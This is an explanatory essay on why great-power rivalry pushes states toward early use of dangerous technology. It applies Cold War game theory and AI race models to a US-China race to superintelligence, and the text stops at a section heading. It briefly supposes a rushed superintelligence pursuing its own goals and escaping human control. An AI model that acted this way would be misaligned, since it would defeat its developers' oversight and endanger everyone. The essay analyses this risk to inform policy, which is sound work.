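# Why great-power rivalry can push states to use dangerous technology first, and what this means for AI

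## The argument and the ideas it uses

States sometimes use a dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will use it if they do not. This can happen even when both sides would prefer that nobody use it. Strategists worked out the reasoning during the Cold War, when they were studying surprise nuclear attack. The same behavior has since become one of the main worries about artificial intelligence, especially in the competition between the United States and China over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

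No such system exists yet, but the competition already shapes policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats that proposal as part of a wider American belief that a race is already under way.

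The argument has four steps:

1. A technology gives an advantage to whichever side uses it first.
2. No authority above the two sides can stop either of them.
3. Each side knows that the other is in the same position.
4. So each side has a reason to use the technology before the other does.

The argument's four steps can apply even to two governments that want only to be left alone. But they show only that a state has a reason to go first, and a stronger reason to wait can outweigh it. How often that happens depends on how large the advantage of going first is and how much each side trusts the other. Most of the dispute about AI is over these two factors.

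### Three senses of "first use"

People who write about AI and war use the idea of going first for three rather different acts.

A state could use AI to find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers and destroy them in a single strike, or to build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would leave the adversary without a nuclear deterrent.

Another is delegation, where a state hands decisions to the technology. The obvious AI case is the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which a state might automate because a crisis may leave human commanders only minutes to act. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they suspect that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

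The last is early deployment, which means putting a system to work before anyone knows it is safe. A country racing towards superintelligence might cut its safety tests short because they take months and its rival is months behind. If the system then pursues its own goals and escapes human control, the result is a disaster for the country even though it won the race.

These acts differ in whom they endanger. A successful attack harms the rival, a bad launch decision by a machine could kill people on both sides, and an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as much as anyone. Evidence about one act is therefore a poor guide to another. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of attack, but it is very little evidence about whether companies and governments will skimp on testing.

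### The security dilemma

The second step of the argument, the lack of a higher authority, is the oldest part. The political scientist John Herz named the resulting problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no higher power over them must worry about attack. They gather power to feel safe, which makes their neighbours feel less safe and gather power too, and the cycle repeats.

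Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain before the First World War had no purely defensive option like this. It needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and whatever Britain intended, a navy that large could also raid any other country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies.

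Intentions can also change. Jervis noted that leaders who sincerely accept the present order cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep accepting it. Political scientists now call it a commitment problem when a state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit the power it will have later.

If that were the whole story, states would be at war constantly, so the useful question is when the dilemma bites. Jervis's answer rests on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. He split this into a question about money (does a dollar of defence offset a dollar of attack?) and a question about timing (with the forces now in hand, is it better to strike or to absorb the blow?). The money question matters most for arms races, the timing question for crises.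 The second variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma exists, but both sides can probably be secure |
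| **Offence and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear missiles show how much the second variable can matter. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so a rival that sees new silos being built cannot tell which use the owner intends. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not suited to hunting other submarines. Each superpower could therefore add submarine missiles without threatening the other's.

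Governments' beliefs about whether weapons favour attack or defence matter as much as the weapons' actual effects. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but governments thought attackers had the advantage and rushed to mobilise.

AI looks bad on the second variable. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of what a given system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A data centre that trains a model to defend computer networks can also train one to break into them. The first variable is much less settled. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons. If these analysts are right, AI belongs in the top left corner of the table.

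### Deterrence, preemption and prevention

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which means that enough of a state's forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Jervis argued that a secure second strike has the same effect as a strong defence, although nobody can stop the missiles. Attacking makes no sense because the attacker's own country would be destroyed in turn.

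A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, shows how much deterrence depends on weapons being secure, meaning able to survive a first strike. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 10% chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 910, over nine times the damage that retaliation would do. At 50% it must be worth more than 102, and at 90% a prize of about 12 is enough. An AI that can track submarines would raise π, which is why people worry about it even if nobody plans to attack.

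Two kinds of attack, driven by different fears, come up often in this literature. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. It makes a preventive attack earlier, because it expects the rival to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Bombing a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence in two years' time would be preventive. Preemption becomes more likely under what the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side fears the other partly because it knows that the other is afraid.

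### A game with numbers

A simple game shows when fear is enough to make a state use a dangerous technology. Two states each choose whether to use it or hold back. Each cell in the table gives the payoff to "our" state, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We use it** | 3 | 1 |

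Both states do best when both hold back. In this version of the game, a state that uses the technology against a rival that has held back, which game theorists call defecting, gets 3. The rival gets 0, the worst outcome. The first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first, is therefore 3.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back gives the state 4p on average, and using the technology gives it 3p + (1 − p). The first is larger when p is above one half, so the state holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

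If T is the payoff from defecting while the rival holds back, a state needs confidence of at least 1/(5 − T) in its rival's restraint to hold back too. When T rises to 3.8 and the other payoffs stay the same, that threshold becomes 1/1.2, or just over 83%. Both states still like mutual restraint best, but a state that is 80% sure of its rival now goes first. The rival can do the same calculation. It knows the first state needs 83% confidence and is unsure whether it has it, so its own confidence falls. Both states end up with 1 when they could have had 4, even though neither made a mistake or meant any harm.

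When T is 5, holding back is worth 4p and using the technology is worth 4p + 1. Going first is one point better for a state however much it trusts its rival, so it never holds back. Trust stops affecting the choice as soon as T passes 4.

The versions with 3 and 3.8 are stag hunts, named after a story in Rousseau that Jervis retells. Hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each prefers the stag but will stay only if he trusts the others to stay, which is why some writers on AI call this a trust dilemma. The version with 5 is a prisoner's dilemma, developed at RAND, the American research institute, in the 1950s. Each of two captured criminals does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if both had kept quiet.

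The type of game determines which measures can help. In a stag hunt, inspections and hotlines can work because they raise p, each state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone doesn't work and the payoffs have to change, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by defecting.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, did most to drive the security dilemma. The game supports this view. If a state could withstand exploitation well enough to get 0.8 instead of 0, and the gain from defecting stayed at 3, the confidence it needs that its rival will cooperate would fall from 50% to about 17%, so it would have more room to wait and see what its rival does.

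He also pointed out that the two sides have much less reason to defect when a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, since each can punish the other's defection in later rounds. A race to build superintelligence may have no later rounds if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

### Which game is the AI race?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability, multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses while the other races becomes less secure, and both cut safety to the minimum. That follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for catastrophe. States in the model care only about being ahead, so they race more or less by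 definition.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing term, the harm from losing control of AI. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Losing control harms both states, and the harm can exceed the whole value of winning. If their leaders think the harm would be low, both states race, and the incentive to race is strongest when they are almost level. If they think it would be high enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, there is a range where the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. There is also a range where the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

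This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. The structure of the argument seems right to me regardless of those numbers, because it depends on how much harm leaders expect. A government that thinks runaway AI is science fiction will act as if it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Waiting keeps the peace in a nuclear standoff, but the AGI race has no second strike, and a state that waits does not reduce the chance of global catastrophe. Even an enormous expected disaster therefore does not deter it from deploying. This claim depends on the rival continuing regardless. If one side's restraint makes the other's more likely, waiting does lower the risk, and the race becomes a stag hunt again.

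### Bostrom's "safe first strike"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general statement of the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks whether some future invention could devastate civilisation by default, and he classifies the ways this might happen. The relevant class here is Type-2a, or "safe first strike". A Type-2a vulnerability exists when, at some level of technology, powerful actors can cause civilisation-devastating harm and "face incentives to use that ability" in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

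The world today is roughly in that condition. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting illegally, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people and governments act from a wide range of motives, prominently including self-interest. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

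The danger in a Type-2a case comes from ordinary leaders. The weapon may be expensive and only great powers may own it, but the incentives would push a normal government to use it first. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies so easy to use that a few fanatics could devastate civilization.

Bostrom illustrates this with a Cold War that went differently. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike, thanks in large part to missile submarines. In his alternative, submarines are easy to track, and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one explosion destroys others over a much wider area. Launches are also very hard to detect, so neither side can fire back on warning. Retaliation might then have been impossible. The side that struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, or at least believed so, and the other side would have been destroyed.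 Bostrom thinks that "mutual fear could easily trigger a dash to all-out war". He adds that the danger would be greater still if conquest were profitable, which would raise the gain from defecting towards 5 in the game above.

Early deployment fits the definition too. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, so they might have gone ahead.

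Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any invention of this kind lies ahead, and people disagree about whether AI is one. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid provoking a race, which could bring war or the loss of human control. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite as a sceptic, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees falling behind as the danger and argues that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

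Specialists in war disagree too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the circumstances that affect how tempting preventive war is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or would mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

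## The case that rivals will strike first

A state that prefers peace can still attack out of fear, either preemptively or preventively. Thomas Schelling analysed the fear behind preemptive attacks, and James Fearon the fear behind preventive ones. Most people who warn that a race to superintelligence could end in war are describing a preventive attack, even when they call it "preemptive".

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

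Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small risk of attack could grow because each side fears the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

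To test the idea, Schelling assumed that each side had a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, perhaps because of irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides knew both chances. He then worked out whether each side's reasoning about the other would make an attack more likely than those chances alone did.

The same test works on the earlier payoff game, where each state gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, and a state that holds back while the other attacks gets 0. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack regardless. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. If a state gets 3 for attacking a rival that holds back, attacking is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6, so the state holds back. If it gets 3.8 instead, attacking is worth 3.24, so the state attacks.

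The small difference between 3.24 and 3.2 determines whether there is a war. When the payoff is 3, war comes only if one side attacks for no good reason, and there is a 64% chance that neither does. When the payoff is 3.8, both sides attack and war is certain. This version requires 83% confidence, so the tipping point is a one-in-six risk of an unprovoked attack.

Schelling looked for a "multiplier", in which every round of "he thinks that I think" adds a little to the risk, but he did not find one between calculating players. Either the basic chance that one side will attack is high enough to justify striking it first, or both sides can see that it isn't, and further rounds of suspicion add nothing to the risk. This result assumes that both sides know the chances, so a state that has to guess how worried its rival is can't rely on it.

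In this model, one dangerous state is enough to cause a war. Suppose everybody knows that we would never attack without cause, but that our rival has a 20% chance of doing so. With a payoff of 3.8, we attack in self-defence, and the rival, predicting this, attacks too. Schelling concluded from cases like this that we would gain by visibly reducing our own ability to achieve surprise, because the rival would then have less to fear from us. It could even make sense to pay for improvements to the rival's warning system. He compared this to one of two distrustful business partners buying the other a padlock he can't afford, so that each has a lock on their shared vault.

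The multiplier does appear when fear itself makes people more likely to shoot, without any decision on their part. The burglar sees that the householder is nervous and becomes nervous too, which frightens the householder further. Warning systems can create the same effect between states. A system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget a state can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then does the same.

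Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis is 2%, plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20%, which is above the one-in-six tipping point. Two states that began with a 2% accident risk would then have reason to attack each other on purpose. Both would be safer if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive, but such an agreement is hard to check because neither can observe how long the other will wait to confirm an alarm.

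### When no peaceful deal is stable

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that reciprocal fear alone causes many wars. If two states both prefer peace and would fight only because each expects the other to, he thinks they could usually avoid war by talking. He also notes an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that no such spiral of fear exists between rational adversaries.

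Fearon's own version of the problem is harsher. He imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight, but with no sheriff to enforce a promise, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated encounters don't solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

He gives an exact condition for when a military advantage creates this situation. Let pf be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and ps its chance if the rival does. Let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of the value of what is in dispute. No peaceful division is stable if pf − ps > cA + cB.

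Suppose two rival states each have a 70% chance of winning the whole stake if they attack first, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the stake by fighting. Each state then expects to gain 60% of the stake by attacking first, so it needs at least that much to keep the peace, and no split can give both states 60%. If the first attacker wins only 55% of the time, each state needs only 45%, so a peaceful split is possible.

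Fearon doubts that leaders often face the extreme case, in which one side is bound to attack however they settle their disputes. European governments apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but he does not find that even they reasoned this way. They had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make war more likely by reducing the room for compromise in a dispute with another cause.

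### The commitment problem

Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common and important than preemptive ones. He attributes them to the commitment problem. A rising state's promises are not binding, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In his model two states divide something of value in every period, forever. The rising state wins a war today with probability p1, and from the next period on with the higher probability p2. The declining state's cost of war is cB. Both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The declining state attacks if

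δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the size of the coming shift in power. The right side is the cost of war multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the states care more about the future. If δ is 0.9, that factor is only 0.01, because the state bears that cost once but lives with a worse peace in every later period. The formula doesn't apply when war is so costly that the declining state would later give up everything rather than fight.

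In a simpler version with an end date, two states share a stake worth 1 over ten years, or 0.1 a year. One of them has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance after the first year. If they fight, each side loses value equal to 10% of the remaining stake.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, to the declining state. To avoid a war, the rival can offer it the whole of year one. From year two, however, the rival could expect 70% of what remains by fighting (an 80% chance of winning, minus 10% lost to the war), so it won't settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 30% of each later year. The best offer is therefore worth 0.1 + 9 × 0.03, or 0.37, which is less than the 0.5 from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

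War leaves the declining state with 0.5 and the rival with 0.3. Both would have done better with a 60:40 split every year, which would have left them with 0.6 and 0.4. The rival would promise that split today, but both states already know that after a year it could do better by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state would offer even less than 0.3 a year. It demands as much as it can, which here would leave the declining state with about 0.1 of each later year and a total of 0.19.

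The two states in this example agree about who would win and know each other's motives, and neither is bent on conquest. This makes the problem harder to fix than Schelling's, because talking over a hotline can't reassure states that already have the facts right.

The declining state can also attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but controlling the region's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power over the United States.

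The commitment problem weakens if the rising state can give away some of its new strength. In the worked example, if the declining state's later chance of winning fell only to 35%, the best deal it could get would be worth just over 0.5, so it would have no reason to attack. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which made them less inclined to attack it.

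### Why a race to superintelligence could invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also give rivals a reason to attack. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are right, they also apply to China and Russia. Either government would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent if an American project succeeded, and might attack to stop the project.

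The attack they have in mind is a limited one on data centres and chip factories, using cyber weapons, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker only has to destroy enough to erase the American lead, not win a war, and it can hope that the United States will put up with the damage because it also wants to avoid a nuclear war.

They allow three exceptions. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the scale required. Or rivals might believe they can win, in which case the race is close and the United States can't count on winning either. The last exception matters most in practice, since the United States and China are both serious competitors. It suggests that two well-matched states would keep racing and that the dangerous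 moment comes when one decides it has lost.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney uses Fearon's paper to reach a similar conclusion. He thinks it more than 50% likely that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. No outside power could then punish it for breaking its promises, so rivals have very little reason to trust promises it makes beforehand. If the country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, rivals would have less to object to and would find the offer attractive compared with a nuclear war.

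In the ten-year example, a decisive advantage cuts the weaker state's later chance of winning to zero and lets the stronger state win with almost no damage to itself. The stronger state would therefore not honour any deal after the first year. Peace is worth 0.1 to the weaker state, and war is worth 0.6 minus the damage it would suffer, so it attacks if that damage would be less than half the value of everything at stake.

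The attack could also come well before the technology exists. Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes this point about a technology that would let one state destroy another's nuclear forces. Everyone can foresee that its owner would be tempted to use it, so a state that expects to be the victim may decide its best chance is to start the war earlier.

Schelling's mechanism applies if each state thinks it can cripple the other's data centres but can't protect its own. Whoever strikes first would then have the only working programme, so even a modest chance that the other side will strike could lead both to attack.

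Secrecy makes all of this harder to manage. Delaney points out that satellites can reveal roughly how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and both sides could then expect to win. The hackers' government can't easily correct the mistake, because if it reveals its access to win a concession, the victim will fix the vulnerability. Fearon describes the same trade-off for war plans in general, where a state that explains how it would win becomes less likely to win.

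### What an attacker would have to believe

We can roughly calculate when an attack would make sense. Suppose a state now has 0.6 of what is in dispute and would keep only 0.1 if its rival came to dominate it. Let b be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival's AI programme will lead to domination, and s the chance that an attack would stop the programme. On average, an attack would then prevent a loss of 0.5 × b × s, so it makes sense only if the expected losses from attacking, including from retaliation, are smaller than that.

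The attack saves about 0.32 if b is 90% and s is 70%, but only 0.03, less than a tenth as much, if b is 20% and s is 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the case for an attack weakens when leaders have ordinary doubts.

They also show a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument. A state that sees a 10% chance of domination expects to lose 0.05. It might well give up 0.01 on a crash programme to avoid most of that loss, but it would be foolish to start a war in which it would lose 0.2. So the assumptions that justify racing don't automatically justify attacking, because a government may race even if it thinks domination is unlikely. The argument works best against people who are certain that superintelligence will bring total dominance, because a rival who shares their certainty has a high b.

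Probably few leaders do. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. Two commenters on Delaney's essay raised similar objections. One, who had spent time on the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because a secure second strike is so hard to undermine. The other expected even very advanced AI to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that emerge too slowly to cause alarm.

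Beliefs can change, however. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan suggests that leaders are paying some attention to AI, though not that they think a rival's data centres are worth a war. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash links the odds of a preventive attack to what leaders believe about powerful AI. The newsletter calls this a trap for people who advise governments, since warnings that might make leaders more careful could also make them more willing to attack. Delaney sees the same problem with transparency. He thinks better shared knowledge of each side's AI probably lowers the risk of war, but a government that learns more about a rival's progress may become more frightened.

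An attack also looks unlikely to work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker would need good intelligence about its rival's progress, and it would have no obvious moment to act. An attack several years early would look unprovoked, and one a month late might achieve nothing. Rendall and colleagues think that states might try cyberattacks but that it is unclear whether these would be enough. Katzke and Futerman's limited strike needs fewer targets, since it only has to erase a lead. But it would only delay the rival's programme, and the attacker would then face an angry rival that was already rebuilding.

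Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack might stay limited. It might, but even a small chance of escalation carries a large expected loss. Suppose nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing everything in dispute, surely an underestimate, and a strike has a 5% chance of provoking it. The risk of retaliation alone then adds an expected loss of 0.05. This exceeds the 0.03 that the doubtful government stood to save by attacking, though a government with the more confident estimates would still attack.

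Burdette and Demelash looked at three scenarios in which the pressure for preventive action could lead to war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. That seems right for the near future, because an attack requires convinced leaders, a vulnerable target and a tolerable risk of retaliation all at once.

### The danger that remains

A race to superintelligence would not necessarily provoke an attack, but Fearon's commitment problem could still lead to one in a narrower range of cases. If one state could see that its rival was about to gain a decisive and permanent advantage, and could still stop it, it would have little reason to trust any promise from the rival. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if leaders could see that the rival's leading AIs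 were undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

The leading state may also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The rough calculation may explain why. A country that already has AGI knows from experience what a rival would gain by building it. If its own AGI improves its cyber weapons and defences, an attack is also more likely to work and less likely to bring ruinous retaliation. A winner's intentions are therefore less reassuring than they first appear, because even a government that raced only to protect itself would have a motive to stop the next country from catching up.

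A war might also start over something other than AI. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Similarly, Fearon believes that preventive motives in general make a government more willing to run risks in a quarrel it already has. In such a crisis, Schelling's problem with warning systems would return. Each side would watch for an attack on its forces or its data centres and would have reason to accept more false alarms.

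## The case that rivals will deploy AI before it is safe

Several researchers have modelled early deployment as a race, and their models disagree about which races are the most dangerous.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with four quantities:

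- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, so each bit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
- Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

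The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's safety level, s. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Skill and resources mostly decide who wins when µ is large, but a weak team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, where µ is 2 and enmity is 1. What happens depends on what they know.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. With n teams, each team's safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 2/2, or 1, so both teams choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

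Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. The formula for a team's safety level becomes its capability divided by (en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the weaker one 0.5. The stronger team wins, with a 40% risk of disaster.

Suppose both teams know everything. If the stronger team sets its safety at 0.6 again, it scores 0.6, and the weaker team could win by setting its own safety just under 0.4. That would give the weaker team nearly a 40% chance of success when it would otherwise get nothing. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.2, the gap between their capabilities, so that its rival could win only by abandoning safety altogether. The risk of disaster is then 80%.

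Enmity raises the risk because a team that hates losing has little more to lose from a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the weaker team would benefit somewhat from its rival's success and would be less willing to gamble. The stronger team could then choose a safety level of 0.4 (the gap divided by enmity), and the risk would fall to 60%.

Knowing a rival's position can also make a race safer. If the two teams' capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4 and the stronger team knew both, it could choose complete safety because it was far ahead. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9, in case its rival was nearly as good.

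Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, but full knowledge doesn't always make it highest. With two teams, and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% when everyone knows everything and 78% when teams know only about themselves. More teams usually mean more risk, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because the winner among many teams is rarely weak enough to need to take risks.

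### Luck

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strange assumption about research. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

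Low decisiveness usually makes a race safer, because cutting corners helps little if the result is mostly luck. It also changes the effect of information. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, a leader with a close rival gains so little from haste that it becomes careful again, while a state that can't see its rival's capabilities changes its behaviour more slowly.

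Whether rivals should reveal their progress depends on how predictable the research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness late in a race and in well-understood fields. If more computing power reliably produces better AI, decisiveness in the AI race may already be fairly high.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and worrying less about safety. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

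The same paper relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems more realistic for AI, since a company that comes second may also run dangerous experiments. In the first race in the table, where the teams know nothing, the risk rises from zero to 50% if both teams' precautions count equally towards safety. This is because each team still bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

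### The laggard who can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states that learn as they compete. In each period a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build. A state with enough knowledge can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If the race lasts long enough, one state masters the technology and can use it without risk.

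When enmity is high and even a crude version of the technology has a good chance of winning, the state that is behind deploys it early despite the danger, because its rival will probably master the technology first. If the trailing state catches up, the risk falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But if enmity is moderate, or the trailing state's technology has almost no chance of winning, that state waits, and a wide gap between the rivals is then safer than a tie.

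This partly contradicts the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes the biggest risks when its rival is close behind. Teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot change it. In the later model, two evenly matched states can both keep learning, and each has a decent chance of winning safely.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each deployment of the most powerful version risks causing a disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state uses the version until it has mastered the technology. If it is below about 17%, both use it at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because states that would have waited now deploy the version early. This is less of a problem at higher levels of enmity, since states are more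 likely to be using the dangerous version already.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

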